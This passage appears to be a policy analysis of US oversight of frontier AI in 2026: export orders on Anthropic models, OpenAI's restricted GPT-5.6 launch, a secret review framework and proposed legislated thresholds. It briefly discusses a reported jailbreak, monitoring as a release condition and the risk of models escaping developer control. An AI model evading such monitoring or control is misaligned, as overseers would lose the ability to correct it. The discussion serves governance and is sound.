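### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick first allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume on 26 June for organisations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 American companies and agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day, after 19 days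 without it.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised to

- give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly;
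- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation. The early-access promise closely resembles the voluntary framework, which came later, so Anthropic agreed to much of the voluntary process while a binding order kept its best product off the market.

Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials use the same kind of language for licensed products.

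### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 openly and had been showing it to the government for about a month before launch. Then the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

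On 26 June, OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

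OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical level. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. The government did not say whether it disagreed with that rating or also wanted to restrict models rated below Critical.

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this in a statement printed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (2026).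 He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

### Why a voluntary review is hard to refuse

A developer can legally decline to show the government its model. But when a congressman asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

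Suppose that cooperating costs a company C, that an export order would cost it W, and that refusing to cooperate brings a chance q of such an order. Refusing is cheaper only if

qW < C, or q < C/W.

GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19. If each day hurt a company equally, it would lose less on average by refusing the review as long as the chance of a withdrawal order was below 13/19, or 68%. But withdrawing a product that customers already depend on is much worse than launching one late. If a day of withdrawal is five times as harmful as a day of delay, the limit falls to 13/(19 × 5), or about 14%. If the review also overlaps with the company's own testing and delays the launch by only one day, the limit falls to about 1%. The shorter period that Sacks praised therefore gives companies more reason to accept the review.

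Cooperation doesn't entirely remove the risk of an order, although the calculation assumes it does. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch and received the order anyway. Cooperation may still lower the risk, and it brings benefits. A company can influence which partners get early access, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that it could also advertise having completed the review. According to Just Security, industries often accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest.

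### Does it amount to licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the fullest version of the argument. It accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one. Others reached a similar conclusion in June, including Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The claim depends on several premises, some with much better evidence than others.

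The government examines models before release. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But examination alone is not licensing. CAISI had already been testing models under voluntary agreements for nearly two years, and no one called that testing licensing.

A licensing authority normally has a standard that applicants must meet. The order provides only for a threshold at which a model becomes covered. It contains no standard for deciding whether a covered model is safe enough to release, although the Center for American Progress argues that the president now determines such standards. The unpublished framework may contain a release standard. If it doesn't, developers cannot know what they must do to pass.

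Lutnick imposed a literal licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so their release depended on permission, at least for foreign users. For GPT-5.6, the White House official's denial is legally correct, since nothing publicly known prohibited OpenAI from launching. But OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request, two weeks after the government had shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor, and OpenAI is unlikely to have felt free to refuse.

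Under a licensing system, going ahead without permission is an offence. Anthropic would have broken the law by serving foreign users without a licence, but other developers would not break it by skipping the review. Commerce would first have to send them a letter of their own, and it might have to defend that letter in court. The government's power over them is therefore closer to a veto than to a licensing system, though a veto can worry a company just as much.

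The rules should also apply to every comparable developer. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* relays leaked details from Axios, which suggest that the framework covers closed models and exempts open-weight ones. People familiar with the matter told Politico that it would cover only the top products of American developers. If both reports are right, the review leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, and cheap Chinese models that American companies use.

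"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. It is less well established as a description of the permanent system, because no public evidence shows that the government has blocked or delayed a model since the framework was finished. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but that the order still creates the test such a regulator would need. That seems right about the order by itself, but Commerce didn't need the order to stop Fable 5.

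### Measured ability and official discretion

Only one part of this system is designed around a capability threshold.

| Decision | Role of measurement | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is covered | A classified test of hacking ability | Where to put the threshold, and whether a particular model has reached it |
| Whether a covered model should be delayed or limited | No published standard | Whether to ask, what to ask for and when to stop |
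| Who gets early access | No published criteria | Which partners to accept, in collaboration with the developer |
| The 12 June order | A report of a jailbreak, which concerned safeguards more than ability | Whether the report justified an order, and whom the order covered |
| The return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CAISI's tests of the safeguards | Whether the safeguards were adequate, and which organisations could use Mythos 5 first |
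| The limited launch of GPT-5.6 | CAISI's tests of the model | How many companies could use it, and for how long |

The government also appears not to have applied a consistent threshold in June. On 22 June, while both of Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) describes it as a rival to Mythos, yet the government did not restrict it. This may be because the model was aimed at security companies and researchers, although Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to vetted security partners.

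In September, OpenAI released Astra, which it had rated Critical, more broadly than the government had first allowed it to release the less capable GPT-5.6. This may have been reasonable, since Astra had stronger safeguards and the government had finished designing its review process by then. Nobody has to publish the results of a review, so outsiders can't tell whether officials approved of the safeguards, asked for changes or didn't object.

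Discretion is useful when a danger is new, and a fixed threshold for hacking ability would not have caught a weakness in Fable's filters. But discretion also makes favouritism hard to detect. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress concedes that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued it, but worries that the same powers would let a president hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. There is no proof that favouritism motivated the June order, but the government gave no written reasons that would let anyone check.

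### The dispute over secrecy

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not disclose the contents or say who had seen them. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

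Officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had already told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about the halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

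In August, senators asked for the standards that officials use to limit access to models, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework in a joint letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote that it "must be public".

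De Mooy proposes a compromise based on older export rules. For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and computing speeds at which controls applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. A company could look up its obligations without learning what the government's experts could break. For AI, she wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and set a maximum length for the review. After that period, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power.

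The comparison is imperfect because a company knows a product's key length from its design but has to test a model for hacking ability. Developers could also train on the test if it were published. But officials could describe the threshold without revealing the test. OpenAI has done this since 2023 with its High and Critical levels, and there is no sign that the descriptions have helped attackers.

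The administration has said little in public about its reasons. Its most detailed justification came in a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. The group sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the process (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

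On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 remaining records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that these include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged material such as internal deliberations. The last exemption looks like the weakest basis for withholding a finished policy that officials have already discussed with companies.

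Others have made a fuller case for secrecy. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but acknowledges that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A columnist in Semafor's *View* argues that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

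Both are good reasons to classify the test and some of its results, but they don't explain why the government must hide how long a review can last, who may take part or how a company can appeal. The executive order requires only the test to be classified, so keeping the whole framework secret is a separate decision.

By early December 2026, the administration had not published the framework. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that nobody outside the process knew which models it covered or whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments. The answer to the second question would matter to the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested many of these models before release. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were no longer in force, but Commerce had not given up its claim to the authority it had used to impose them. Bills in Congress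 would replace the arrangement with a statute, but for now developers can find out whether they may release a model only by asking the government.

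## Proposals for thresholds set by law or shared by all developers

In the second half of 2026, legislators and company leaders proposed common rules to replace or supplement the thresholds that each AI developer writes for itself. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated in November, proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels. On 30 November, Dario Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and hours later OpenAI proposed shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. None of these proposals is in force.

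| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | What it measures | What a developer must show | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Each developer, within minimum rules from the Commerce Department | Abilities that could cause a catastrophe | For the largest developers, that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Fines, or an emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
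| Hazard levels | Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies | Danger from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control | Safeguards that match the model's level | Liability and penalties, described only for defence AI |
| Amodei's outline | Legislation | Abilities, compared with progress on safety | Risk assessments, tests and audits | The government could block training or deployment |
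| OpenAI's shared limits | Not settled | How well a model predicts text, plus other tests | Adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model | Not settled |

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte then introduced a rewritten version, the FRONTIER Act, whose text is dated 22 July.

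The bill uses the same compute threshold as California and New York, 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above it must report incidents and publish information about its models. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, says about five companies are in this group.

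The auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verification organisation must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Neither state law requires anyone to make that judgement. Commerce must revoke a verification organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict even though developers hire them.

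But the standard they apply sets no fixed limit on risk, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hypothetical model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion. It would pass if its expected benefits were $50 billion and fail if they were $5 billion. A company could therefore justify a more dangerous model by forecasting larger benefits.

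The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if more efficient training made a lower one necessary. The dangers it covers include help with a "cyber weapon", which seems to close SB 53's gap for attacks that people direct.

Violating the FRONTIER Act would cost up to $1 million a day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), so a year-long violation could cost up to $365 million.

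The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was rewriting it again and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on developers but also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

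President Trump is the main obstacle to any of these bills. He prefers "self-policing", and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January. Even if they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects narrower measures, such as rules against the theft of model weights, to do better.

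### Federal hazard levels

The hazard-level paper proposes that government bodies, rather than companies, choose the thresholds. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common scale within six months, with required safeguards for each level. They would test the scale against real incidents.

The paper borrows from the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. Anthropic also modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels in 2023, but it defined the AI levels itself.

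The comparison between pathogens and AI models is weak because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is about to handle and can look up the precautions, while a developer finds out what a model can do only by testing it. By then, someone could steal the model. Agencies would therefore need a provisional level for models in training, based on a forecast of their abilities.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to models and facilities, and would check during development whether the safeguards match each model's risk. This would fix a problem with GPT-6 Astra's release, when outside testers saw only parts of the evidence for OpenAI's decision.

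The paper is less clear about what examiners could do if a company ignored them. It describes civil liability and penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly disregard warning signs, but only in its section on military and intelligence AI. It doesn't explicitly give examiners the power to stop a release, so they might identify a dangerous model and be unable to prevent the company from launching it.

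### Amodei's legislative outline

Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments before companies train powerful models, use them internally or release them. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), and independent evaluators would get the same kind of access employees have.

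He also wants to control the speed of development. The government could block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without matching progress on safety. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing this wait to a "control rod" in a reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

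An auditor could enforce the waiting period by checking dates and access logs, without having to decide how dangerous the model is. This fits Martin and Kelly's argument in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026) that rules can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. But the rule would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones. Companies could also keep using older models for research in the meantime, or split a large improvement into small updates and argue that none counts as a new model.

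Amodei's outline goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had already shared with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Under his outline, companies that follow the rules could still be liable for harm.

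*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Some critics want a ban instead of a slower pace. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Crowell & Moring note that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research and to get into secured systems without authorisation. Some existing models can arguably do both, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how many of the criteria a model has to meet.

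### OpenAI's shared limits and perplexity

OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond their understanding. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

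OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates a probability for every token that could come next. Testers take a text that the model didn't see in training and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average these results over all n tokens:

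log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Perplexity is e raised to this power. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. A lower number means better prediction.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The table is based on the summary in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, and its perplexity values are calculated assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

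| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | More such abilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. A developer can therefore use a perplexity threshold to decide when to stop and look for new dangers, but not to predict which dangers it will find. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that a perplexity threshold has an advantage over a compute threshold, because much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computation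 more efficiently.

Log-perplexity values from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might each give the word "biosecurity" a probability of one quarter. One treats it as a single token, so its log-perplexity for that word is −ln(1/4), or about 1.39. The other splits it into "bio" and "security" and gives each part a probability of one half, so its average per token is −ln(1/2), or about 0.69. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well. Testers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

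Choosing the test text is harder. Repetitive computer code is easier to predict than conversation, and a model does better on the kinds of text that dominated its training. Developers would have to agree on one test text and keep it out of everyone's training data. They would also have an incentive to score badly, since a worse score would keep them under the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers the companies' current scores not directly comparable, and that Pachocki has not proposed a value for the first limit.

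Perplexity also doesn't reflect much of what happens after initial training. A developer could stop just short of the limit and then make the model far more capable by teaching it to reason at length. InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges this gap. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's plan to combine perplexity with other tests is therefore essential.

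To pass the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can monitor the model. OpenAI chose this test because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. It hasn't said what share of violations the monitors must catch. A minimum would matter because some monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits. If enforcement is voluntary, the plan has the same weakness as Anthropic's original pause.

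### Fixed thresholds or official discretion

Fixed thresholds would treat every developer alike. With a published threshold, Anthropic could have challenged the June order by pointing to the comparable OpenAI model that the government left alone. A common threshold would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company that paused would know that its rivals had to meet the same standard.

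A threshold set by law or shared by all developers would also give outside examiners something definite to check. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government rather than by companies.

But a threshold needs a test, and tests quickly become outdated. If Congress had written the hacking benchmark ExploitBench into law in June, by September it would have been useless for ranking stronger models, because GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score.

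Some of the necessary tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that one proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that will take years to develop. The hazard-level paper allows six months for its scale, and the FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main regulations. In that time, agencies could probably describe hazard levels, as companies already do, but they probably couldn't build reliable tests for all of them.

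A single licensing body might also lack the necessary expertise. The FRONTIER Act would spread the work among several verification organisations, each with its own methods. A developer might then look for the most lenient one. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make review by the National Security Agency compulsory, whereas the process under Trump's executive order is voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and that developers could release a model if the government missed its deadline.

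Approving a model automatically when the agency runs out of time would let an understaffed agency approve a dangerous model, but requiring a decision before release would let it hold up harmless models indefinitely. Automatic approval seems the better default for a model on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. For published weights, which nobody can recall, it is better to wait. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, likewise calls for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

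De Mooy would let officials keep limited discretion. They would choose from a short list of outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a fixed delay. They would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another authority. This seems better than putting a test score in a statute or leaving everything to officials. Congress can decide which dangers count, who must undergo review and what officials may do, while agencies update the tests.

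The FRONTIER Act's emergency power needs similar limits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines only as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Anthropic's draft would make the department ask a federal judge first. Going to court would take time, but it would make the power much harder to use against a disfavoured company.

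### Tool permissions in the proposals

The four main proposals deal with whether a company may train, use or release a model. None lists tools to withhold from a dangerous model or actions that need a person's approval.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting a threshold for tool use in models already on the market. It treats a new feature as a "substantial modification" if the feature makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and the Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria. Connecting a chatbot to laboratory equipment would probably count. But the definition concerns how the developer deploys its model, so it may not cover a customer who adds the same connection.

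Amodei's waiting period is more like a permission, since it would temporarily forbid using a model for one kind of work. Hazard levels could also take tools into account if agencies copied biosafety rules more closely. Under those rules, a laboratory's precautions depend on the procedure as well as the pathogen, and work that sprays droplets into the air needs more protection. Similarly, a model could be assigned one level when it only answers questions and a higher one when it can run commands on the open internet.

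Gottheimer has also proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to write standards with several layers of security for organisations that use AI agents. These standards could cover the permissions that companies such as ExxonMobil now work out for themselves. NIST usually writes guidance rather than binding rules, so another law or regulator might have to make the standards binding.
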